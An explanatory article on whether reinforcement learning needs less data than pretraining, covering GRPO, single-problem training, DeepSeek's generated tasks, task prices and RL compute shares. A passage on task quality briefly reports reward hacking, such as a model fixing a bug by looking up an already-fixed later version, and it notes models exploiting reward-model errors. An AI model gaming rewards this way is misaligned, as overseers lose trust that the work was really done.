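# Does reinforcement learning need far less data than pretraining, and what does that mean for AI timelines?

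## What is being compared when people say reinforcement learning needs less data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word) across a huge body of writing. Later stages train this base model to follow instructions and solve problems. In one of them, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training rewards the successful attempts, which makes similar ones more likely. For years developers spent far less on RL than on pretraining, and many people came to think of RL as the stage that needs little data.

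In a well-known 2016 comparison, the AI researcher Yann LeCun described intelligence as a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of the cake, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. Pretraining is the modern form of unsupervised learning. The RLHF Book's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling* applies the comparison to language models and adds that RL teaches only "a few bits" of information from a few training samples. But bits and samples are different units, and RL's share of the total depends a great deal on which one is used.

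### The training stages

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. An optimizer then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. This happens at every position in the text. Because the text already contains the correct next token, nobody has to label the data, and developers can use trillions of tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its base model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion.

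Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to example answers, which the model learns to imitate. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens each, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That makes roughly 4.3 billion tokens, over 3,000 times fewer than in pretraining. An earlier version of the model generated most of the examples, about 600,000, and DeepSeek kept only the attempts that reached a correct answer.

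In RL fine-tuning, the model gets a task, produces a complete attempt (a rollout) and receives a reward, with no answer to copy. The environment is the software that provides the setting, any tools and the checker that calculates the reward. SFT usually comes first, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped it for an experimental model called R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They rewarded correct final answers and a prescribed layout, but did not score the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

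The comparison depends on where the reward comes from. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect judgments about which of two answers people prefer, train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, and use it to score the rollouts. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores them, e.g. by matching a number or running tests on a program. A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors. DeepSeek had this problem with R1, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL stage. An AI model had supplied the preference judgments on helpfulness, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) classifies as RL from AI feedback. Training runs can be much longer when the checker is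 hard to fool, so the small RL stages of the RLHF years are a poor guide to how much RL a developer can usefully do.

### One update, step by step

Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A single competition problem with a known answer can serve as an example.

The current model writes a group of rollouts for that one problem, sixteen in the case of R1. It picks its tokens with some randomness, so the attempts differ. The checker gives 1 to each rollout that ends in the right answer and 0 to the others. Suppose four of the sixteen are right. The group's average reward is then 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43. Each rollout now gets a score relative to its group, the advantage:

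advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The four correct rollouts each score +1.73 and the twelve wrong ones −0.58. The optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the correct rollouts slightly more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. The algorithm keeps the change small by no longer counting a rollout once its probability has moved past a set ratio, and by penalizing drift from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model. The updated model then writes new rollouts for other problems, and the cycle repeats.

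If only one of the sixteen rollouts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a rare success affects the update more than a common one. If all sixteen had succeeded, or all had failed, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing about the task from the group. The RLHF Book reports that many developers therefore sample a batch of attempts in advance and keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. Counting only the tasks they keep leaves out this sampling, which also uses compute.

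GRPO's design also requires many rollouts. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward instead. Because that average requires several attempts at the same prompt, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. R1-Zero used only 16, but with 32 problems per step and 10,400 steps, the run produced about 5.3 million rollouts.

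### The units

The most striking claims are about the number of distinct tasks. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a service that let customers apply RL to its models, and told them that "dozens" of examples would be enough. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* reported this and added that the outlet's own similar training had used hundreds of thousands of rollouts on only a few thousand prompts. These figures are compatible because the model practises on the same tasks many times, so someone can supply a small number of tasks and still get a large number of rollouts.

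Rollouts also vary in length. R1-Zero's could run to 32,768 tokens for most of training and to 65,536 near the end, whereas *DeepSeekMath* capped its rollouts at 1,024. The number of generated tokens is therefore a better measure of the work involved, but it is a bad measure of the feedback, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit however long the attempt was, while pretraining provides a target at every token.

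Training runs can also be compared by the resources they use. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP is the standard measure of a training run. GPU-hours count the time chips spend working or waiting, and multiplying them by the hourly rental price gives the cost in money.

Human labour is easy to overlook because it happens before training begins. An RLVR task is only as good as its checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training problems because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition sites that do not publish their test cases, so it had to make its own. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest kept those that caught known wrong ones. Compute replaced much of the manual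 work, but somebody had to design the procedure, and it relied on human submissions already marked right or wrong.

### From tokens to FLOP, and from FLOP to GPU-hours

The usual estimate of training compute is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor of six. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Learning also requires a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on the parameters and on the signals from earlier layers. Each of those two calculations takes as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same figure and observed that attending to earlier text takes relatively little extra compute when the text is short compared with the width of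 the model. For models that activate only part of the network for each token, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts only the active parameters in its methods page, *Estimation*. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

An RL token takes more compute than a pretraining token. Generating it takes a forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes a training pass, which is another 6, for a total of 8 compared with 6 in pretraining. Based on the breakdown that Besta and colleagues give, a reference model adds 2 more if it processes every rollout, and PPO adds about 8 to run and train a second network of the same size. An RL token thus takes between 1.3 and 3 times as much compute as a pretraining token, not counting any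 learned reward model. Long rollouts increase this further. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that with an average length of 4,000 tokens, attention roughly doubled the compute needed for generation, from 2 operations per active parameter to 4.

The larger difference is in time. Generation is a quarter of the arithmetic by the count above, but it takes most of the training time. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured training with answers of up to about 16,000 tokens and found that rollouts took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. *TAILROLL* (2026) found 50% to 76% on its own workloads.

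One reason is that a model can read a known text in parallel but has to write a new one token by token, because each token depends on those before it. The chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, as the main limit. Another reason is that rollouts differ greatly in length, and chips sit idle while the few longest ones finish. *History Rhymes* recorded a chip that was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase, and in *TAILROLL* the generating hardware as a whole was idle for 17% to 57% of it. Engineers can recover part of this lost time. Besta and colleagues point out that a system can score finished rollouts while others are still running, although nothing removes the token-by-token dependency within one rollout.

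Analysts express all this as utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and SFT and 5% to 20% for RL. Their appendix instead gives 1% to 10% for RL, which indicates how uncertain the number is. The same arithmetic costs twenty times as much at 1% as at 20%.

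### An invented example

The numbers in this example don't describe a real model. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It then runs RL on 10,000 tasks, with 64 rollouts per task and 10,000 tokens per rollout. Each task description is 150 tokens long. The chips have a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, rent for $2 an hour, and reach 30% utilization in pretraining and 10% in RL. RL takes 8 operations per parameter per token. Writing and checking a task costs $100, and the pretraining text is free, which somewhat understates the cost of pretraining.

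The table also includes a longer run, in which the model goes through the same 10,000 tasks a hundred times. That much repetition is plausible, since the RLHF Book describes RL fine-tuning that makes hundreds or thousands of passes over a small dataset.

| Unit | Pretraining | RL, one pass | Ratio | RL, 100 passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text supplied from outside (tokens) | 10 trillion | 1.5 million | 6.7 million to 1 | 1.5 million | 6.7 million to 1 |
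| Feedback signals (next-token targets or rewards) | 10 trillion | 640,000 | 16 million to 1 | 64 million | 160,000 to 1 |
| Tokens read or generated | 10 trillion | 6.4 billion | 1,600 to 1 | 640 billion | 16 to 1 |
| FLOP | 6 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^21 | 1,200 to 1 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 12 to 1 |
| GPU-hours | 5.6 million | 14,000 | 390 to 1 | 1.4 million | 4 to 1 |
| Money, including task building | $11 million | $1.03 million | 11 to 1 | $3.8 million | 3 to 1 |

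Tasks and tokens are different units, so the ratio of 10 trillion tokens to 10,000 tasks, a billion to one, is meaningless. Even with matched units, the ratio for the one-pass run ranges from 11 to 1 up to 16 million to 1, depending on the unit. In that run, the chips for RL cost about $28,000 and building the tasks costs $1 million. With a hundred passes over the same tasks, the chips cost $2.8 million, and the gap in GPU-hours between pretraining and RL shrinks from a factor of 390 to a factor of 4.

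### The two claims

People who use RL's data needs to draw conclusions about the future of AI rely on two claims. One is that the gap between RL and pretraining is several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In the invented example, this is true of supplied text and feedback in both runs, but of tokens and FLOP only in the short run. It is clearly false of GPU-hours in the long run.

The other claim is that the gap brings capable AI closer. A model that had to learn month-long projects from scratch might need an enormous number of very long attempts to get enough rewards to learn from. The compute required could put such a model decades away. If pretraining already provides most of the ability and a modest number of long attempts is enough for the rest, training takes less compute and the model arrives sooner.

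That inference works only if the gap exists in whatever unit is scarce. If developers are short of chips, GPU-hours matter most, and having a small set of tasks helps little. If they are short of problems with trustworthy checkers, the number of tasks matters more, and extra chips help only while models still learn from repeating the same tasks. The gap also has to persist when training moves from competition problems to long projects, where a rollout can use far more tokens and may still end in a single reward.

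## How many training tasks does reinforcement learning need?

The number of tasks needed depends on how wide a range of abilities the developer wants and how many attempts at each task the developer can pay for. Researchers have doubled a small model's score on a mathematics test by training it on a single problem. DeepSeek used about 85,000 tasks to teach one general-purpose model to work with software tools.

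### Human feedback, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI's early RLHF experiments used very little human data. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage. They used 5,000 choices to train the model to write more cheerfully or descriptively, and people preferred the result to the original model's text at least 86% of the time. Using four times as many choices made almost no difference. Summarizing took 60,000 choices, and the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Each run used 2 million rollouts, far more than the number of human judgments.

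*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) collected 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The base models had been pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens. A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit, so all the comparison results would fit into about 8 kilobytes. Yet people preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was fine-tuned only to imitate human summaries. The RL stage used about 273,000 posts and 1 million rollouts, or three to four per post. Each summary had fewer than 48 tokens, so the model generated at most 48 million tokens during RL, less than 1/4,000 of the number used in pretraining.

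OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. People ranked between four and nine answers to each reward-model prompt. That gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, or between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons in total, although comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. The RL stage had 256,000 rollouts, about eight per prompt.

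Two details make InstructGPT's data needs look less modest. RL alone lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, so OpenAI mixed in about 2 million pretraining examples, which was eight for every rollout and many times the number of prompts. The reward model also quickly overfitted when OpenAI trained it on the same human rankings more than once, i.e. it learned the particular examples and became worse at judging new ones. Training it further therefore required more human labour. An automatic checker removes this constraint because it stays equally reliable however many attempts at a problem it scores.

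### One problem, two million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem with a known answer. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on a random set of 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

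Training on one problem reduced only the number of distinct problems used. The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, which makes 1,024 rollouts per training step. They used the same batch size for the larger sets. The table shows the version of each model with the best MATH500 score, so its scores are slightly higher than those above. The rollout counts are the number of steps multiplied by 1,024.

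| Distinct problems | Best MATH500 score | Training steps | Rollouts | Rollouts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 75.4% | 1,160 | 1.19 million | 160 |
| 1,209 | 75.2% | 1,160 | 1.19 million | 980 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 2,000 | 2.05 million | 1.02 million |
| 1 | 74.4% | 1,940 | 1.99 million | 1.99 million |

The run on one problem used two thirds more rollouts than the run on 1,209 problems. Each rollout could generate up to 3,072 tokens, so the one-problem run may have generated as many as 6 billion tokens.

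The researchers also used compute to find good problems. They first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps, about 512,000 rollouts, and ranked the problems by how much the model's success on each had varied. This search probably mattered less than it seems, since problems from the bottom of the ranking worked too. Of the fourteen problems they trained on one at a time, twelve raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 percentage points. The other two were a problem with a wrong answer key and one that was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either. *Beyond Variance* (2026), a follow-up that trains on two problems, selects them with a short round of trial attempts that takes little compute compared with the training itself.

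### What one problem can teach

One of the problems asks how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail. It left the model very little mathematics to learn, because even before training the model usually set up the equation correctly and got as far as the last step, the cube root of 2,048, where its answers varied. In 128 attempts, it gave 12.7, the more accurate value, 57.8% of the time and 12.8, the value in the answer key, 6.3% of the time.

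The model could learn to use the mathematics it already knew. Before training, it sometimes failed to give a final answer or did not put it in the form that the test requires. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to fixing these failures, both in the 1,209-problem run and in some of the single-problem runs. One control experiment suggests how large that part may be. They removed the reward for correct answers and trained only with an entropy term, which encourages the model to vary its output. Its MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%, compared with 74.8% when they used the reward and the other usual terms. So the model gained about 27 of the 39 points without any information about which answers were right.

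The other 11 points or so came from rewarding success on a problem that the model soon mastered. Its accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps. But in a run on a different problem, from geometry, the average over the six tests rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The advantage formula may explain this. If the model is right 99% of the time, a group of eight attempts still contains a failure about 8% of the time, so around ten of the 128 groups in each batch provide something to learn from. The model also finds new ways to write out the solution, and it can carry over habits such as rechecking a calculation to other problems. Words like "recheck" became more frequent in its test answers. Without the entropy term, the attempts became more alike, and progress largely stopped after about step 150.

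After about 1,400 training steps on the sail problem alone (1.4 million attempts) and 1,800 on the geometry problem alone (1.8 million attempts), the model began to surround its correct working on that problem with meaningless text in several languages. Its answers to the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

A later experiment also indicates that a small number of texts can capture what such runs teach. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) took the 4,096 rollouts from the last step of an RL run and trained the original base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate them. The resulting model matched the one produced by the full run. On MATH-500, training on a random 2,048 of the rollouts was enough to do this, and training on 16 came within 3.3 percentage points. This method doesn't replace the RL run, because only a model that has been through most of the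 run can write those rollouts. But if a few thousand texts contain everything the run taught, it is less surprising that the run needs few problems.

Results on other models were weaker. With the same sail problem, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500, and its average over the six tests rose by only 1.5 points. The full set of 1,209 problems did little better, with 2.3 points. More telling is a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. On AMC 2023, a set of American competition problems, it scored 60.9% before RL, 71.6% after training on one problem and 80.6% after training on 1,209. Its average over the six tests rose by 6.9 points with one problem, 9.4 with four and 10.5 with sixteen. This model had presumably picked up the right answer format and most of the useful habits before RL began, so it had more to gain from variety. Frontier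 models resemble it more than they resemble an untrained base model. (Whether any of these gains are new abilities is the subject of a later section.)

### Where repetition stops working

Most open research uses thousands or tens of thousands of problems. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 competition problems, selected from a public collection of about 40,000. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used over 50,000 mathematics problems to train models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These sets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

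Tan and colleagues also measured the effect of repeating problems. They kept the total number of problems presented to the model constant, counting repeats, but drew them from smaller and smaller sets. Repeating a set up to 25 times did no significant harm to the final model's results on unseen problems, but repeating it 100 times caused clear overfitting. In a run that presents 50,000 problems, counting repeats, 25 repetitions would mean a set of 2,000 problems, and 100 repetitions would mean a set of 500.

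This is hard to reconcile with the one-problem runs, in which the model saw the same problem about 250,000 times. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups measured success. Wang and colleagues report the best version of the model from each run, which leaves out any later decline, while Tan and colleagues compare final models. The entropy term probably also helped the one-problem runs, and the training formula Tan and colleagues give doesn't include one. Tan and colleagues' figure is safer for planning because it comes from many model sizes and doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

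Sampling more attempts, or rollouts, at each problem is another way to get more training out of a fixed set. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how much this helps. They used one set of 6,000 problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and another of 5,000 that it solved at most 6% of the time. The best number of rollouts per problem grew with the compute budget, then levelled off. On the easier set, 2,048 rollouts per problem did no better than 512, and on the harder set the plateau came sooner. Cheng and colleagues argue that a plateau is expected with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. In supervised learning, too, a larger model eventually stops improving unless it gets more data.

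Even before that plateau, extra attempts at each problem can take more compute than extra problems would for the same gain. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 64 attempts per problem with 5 on school mathematics. The model learned much more from each problem with 64 attempts, but it generally learned more per FLOP with 5, and both ended at a similar level. *Prompt replay* (2026) found a similar pattern when it reused problems that the model solved about half the time. Accuracy rose faster at first, but with aggressive reuse the gains could level off earlier, and ordinary training eventually caught up. Repeating problems therefore makes sense mainly for a developer with few problems and many chips.

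Repeating tasks cannot make up for a lack of harder ones, because a group of attempts is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts has a 72% chance of containing no successes. A group of 64 lowers that chance to 27% but takes four times the compute. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build RL environments. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. As the model improves, more of its tasks become too easy to be useful, and the developer must find new ones that it solves only some of the time.

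### How DeepSeek made 85,000 tasks

That is one reason developers now produce tasks in bulk. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives exact counts for the tasks that trained the model to work as an agent, which means taking many steps with tools to reach a goal.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Origin of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated by AI |
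| Fixing problems in software | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 1,827 environments generated by AI | Generated by AI |

The total of 85,267 excludes the mathematics and other reasoning problems that DeepSeek used in the same RL stage, so the full number of tasks was higher.

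DeepSeek built the software tasks from millions of bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each report was paired with the change that fixed the bug. An AI agent tried to install each project and run its tests. DeepSeek kept a pair only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before. Judging by the counts, at most about one in a hundred of the original pairs became a training task.

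For general tool use, DeepSeek had an agent build the environment as well. The agent starts from a category such as travel planning, collects relevant data from the internet, stores them in a database and writes tools for looking them up. It then proposes a simple task, together with a program that solves it using only those tools and another program that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises either program until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process, adding tools where necessary. One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which no hotel, restaurant or attraction appears twice and the budget for meals depends on the price of the hotel. Such a plan is easy to check but hard to find, because there are so many combinations to search.

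DeepSeek then kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. If every candidate got the full 100, the model made over 440,000 attempts on the 4,417 tasks that were kept, plus more on those that were rejected. The remaining tasks were difficult. On a random sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded on its first attempt 12% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 62% of the time.

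The method has two weaknesses. The same agent writes the task, the solution and the checker, so if it misunderstands the task, the solution and checker may agree on a wrong answer. The 100-attempt filter also removes tasks well beyond the current model, which is sensible for training but means developers have to generate and filter tasks again as their models improve. Running 100 attempts is affordable when a task takes an agent minutes, but could become a major expense when it takes days.

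### What a task costs

Developers also buy tasks. According to interviews that Barber and Denain published around the start of 2026, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. The invented example in the previous section assumed $100 per task, which is below the usual range. Some environments are priced separately. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Such an environment can support hundreds of tasks, whereas in programming each task often has its own environment. Contracts commonly run to six or seven figures per quarter, and a customer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

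At these prices, DeepSeek's 85,000 tasks would have cost between $17 million and $170 million. That is more than most academic groups could pay, which explains the appeal of generating tasks instead. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments within a year. Spent entirely on tasks at the same prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. This is only a rough indication of how many tasks a leading developer might want, because the spending was only under discussion and some of it would go on the environments themselves.

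Compute still costs developers more than tasks do. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL, which is more than the price of most tasks. A developer who saves a few hundred dollars by buying a poor task may therefore waste several times as much training on it.

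Many tasks are also poor. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. In one example, a model told to fix a bug looks up a later version of the code in which programmers have already fixed it. Preventing this takes many rounds of testing. Another interviewee complained about hastily built copies of websites too full of errors to be useful. Finding experts to write tasks is apparently easier than supervising them, making sure they don't simply have a language model do the work, and checking what they deliver. One founder said that the difficulty of this supervision and checking was what kept the company from earning more.

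The supply of training tasks therefore depends more on quality control than on the price of a task. Spending more helps only to the extent that a developer can tell good tasks from bad ones, which gets harder as tasks get longer and have more than one acceptable solution. One researcher noted that many programs can pass the same tests even though some are much better designed than others.

### One benchmark or broad competence

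The one-problem experiments support the narrow claim that a few tasks, or even one, can greatly raise a small model's scores on mathematics tests if the model already has most of the necessary knowledge and the developer can run a million or more rollouts. The claim that a few tasks would also be enough to make a model competent across many kinds of work has much weaker support, and most of the evidence is against it.

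Tan and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, then tested them on other subjects as well. Scores on unseen mathematics problems rose steadily, from school level to competition level. Scores on programming and science questions barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Since tens of thousands of mathematics problems did so little for programming, the number of problems is not what limits programming scores.

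Wang and colleagues found that training on the single geometry problem also raised their model's score on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, from 48.0% to 55.8% on the easy part and from 30.2% to 33.4% on the hard part. Training on the 1,209 problems lowered both scores. But the gains are weak evidence of broad competence. The questions usually have four options, so 30% is not far above guessing, and a model that had only become better at stating its choice would also score higher.

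In a more relevant experiment, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had been through supervised fine-tuning and applied RL only on the generated general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use in environments it had never encountered. An earlier model whose RL had covered only programming and web search showed no such improvement. The general tasks are also more similar to the tests, so their variety may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that RL on a few thousand tasks from many settings can improve tool use in new environments in a way that RL in two settings cannot, however many tasks those two provide.

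*Forge* (2026) varied the number of task types more directly, using optimization problems that are hard to solve exactly. Models trained on ten types scored 53.6 on tests outside the training domain, compared with 53.0 for models trained on three types with 3.3 times as much data per type. The direction agrees with DeepSeek's result, but a difference of 0.6 points could easily be noise, and *Forge* draws a stronger conclusion from it than the evidence supports.

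Developers' purchases are also indirect evidence that broad competence requires many training tasks. If a few were enough, nobody would need to discuss spending a billion dollars on more. Barber and Denain's interviewees described growing demand for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and for longer tasks that span several programs. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Founders of companies that sell environments have an interest in saying that developers need many of them, but the developers who buy them have no such interest and are also building their own.

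Broad competence therefore seems to require tens of thousands of varied tasks at the least, and the leading developers may want millions.

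## How much compute does reinforcement learning use compared with pretraining?

In 2022, the RL stage of InstructGPT used less than 2% as much compute as OpenAI had used to pretrain the underlying model. Four years later, Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, used more compute on a model after pretraining than had gone into pretraining it. Developers of general-purpose models have also increased the compute they use after pretraining relative to pretraining, but it is hard to tell by how much, because few of them publish a figure and those that do count different things.

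Many of the figures are for post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including SFT and the generation of example answers, so they are only upper limits for RL. Most figures compare the later stage with pretraining alone. A figure of 100% means the later stage used as much compute as pretraining, or half of the two combined.

### InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to pretrain the largest GPT-3 model. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. For the InstructGPT model of the same size, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, or 0.13% and 1.6% of the pretraining compute.

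Even 1.6% probably overstates the compute used for RL, because it includes about 2 million pretraining examples that OpenAI mixed into that stage. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts such text separately, at the same compute per token as pretraining. If each example filled GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, OpenAI trained on about 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining text during the RL stage. With 175 billion parameters, that would take about 51 petaflop/s-days. Only about 9 of the stage's 60 petaflop/s-days would then have gone into generating rollouts and learning from them, or 0.25% of pretraining compute.

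### DeepSeek-R1-Zero in GPU-hours and in FLOP

RL still made up only a small share of training compute in the first reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How well does RL scale* that it added about 1% to the compute used to train the base model.

DeepSeek is the only developer of that period to have published its GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero trained on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same kind of chip, so the RL run used 3.8% as much compute as pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour, the RL run cost $202,000.

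Training R1, the model that DeepSeek released for general use, took another 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating its SFT data took 5,000. R1's training built on R1-Zero's outputs, so the fairer total for R1 includes R1-Zero's GPU-hours too, which brings it to 147,000, or 5.5% of pretraining. This total excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips.

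The R1-Zero run used an estimated 0.3% to 0.7% as many FLOP as pretraining. Its 5.3 million rollouts grew longer during training. If they averaged 4,000 tokens, the model generated 21 billion tokens, and if they averaged 10,000, it generated 53 billion. At roughly 12 operations per active parameter for each token, including attention and the reference model, the run took between 0.9 × 10^22 and 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 for pretraining.

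The two measures differ because generation uses chips inefficiently. DeepSeek's pretraining ran at about 35% of the peak speed that Denain and Wu assume for the H800, while the R1-Zero run reached between 3% and 7%. The R1-Zero range fits the lower of the two utilization rates they assume for RL.

Pretraining used 26 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's RL run, but 140 to 350 times as many FLOP. InstructGPT's paper reports operations rather than chip time, so the two models are best compared in FLOP. RL used 0.25% to 1.6% as many FLOP as pretraining for InstructGPT in 2022, and 0.3% to 0.7% as many for R1-Zero in early 2025, so it had hardly gained on pretraining. Both stages had grown in absolute size, and each RL operation took more chip time.

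### Grok 4 and the chart without a scale

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched Grok 4. According to The Information, xAI said it had used 10 times as much compute for RL as it had for Grok 3. A chart in the launch video seemed to show that Grok 4's RL used as much compute as its pretraining, and many people concluded that RL compute had caught up.

The chart is weak evidence that Grok 4's RL used as much compute as its pretraining. In *xAI's Grok 4*, Nathan Lambert (2025), a researcher who specializes in post-training, pointed out that the chart's vertical axis had no labels and warned readers not to treat the chart as precise. The tenfold increase over Grok 3 doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how much RL compute Grok 3 used. If Grok 3's RL had used 1% as much compute as pretraining, as Ord estimates for the first reasoning models, Grok 4's would have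 used about 10%. RL could have matched pretraining only if it had already reached 10% with Grok 3. It is also unclear whether xAI was counting GPU-hours or FLOP. If RL's GPU utilization was a third of pretraining's, equal GPU-hours would mean RL used a third as many FLOP.

The absolute size of Grok 4's RL run is less uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million, though it warns that xAI's statements are often vague. If half of those hours went to RL, the run was about 1,200 times the size of R1-Zero's. If RL used only a tenth as much compute as pretraining, the run was still about 220 times as large. The hours are comparable because the H100 has the same peak speed as the H800 chips DeepSeek used. Either way, the size of RL runs grew more than 100-fold from DeepSeek's to xAI's within half a year.

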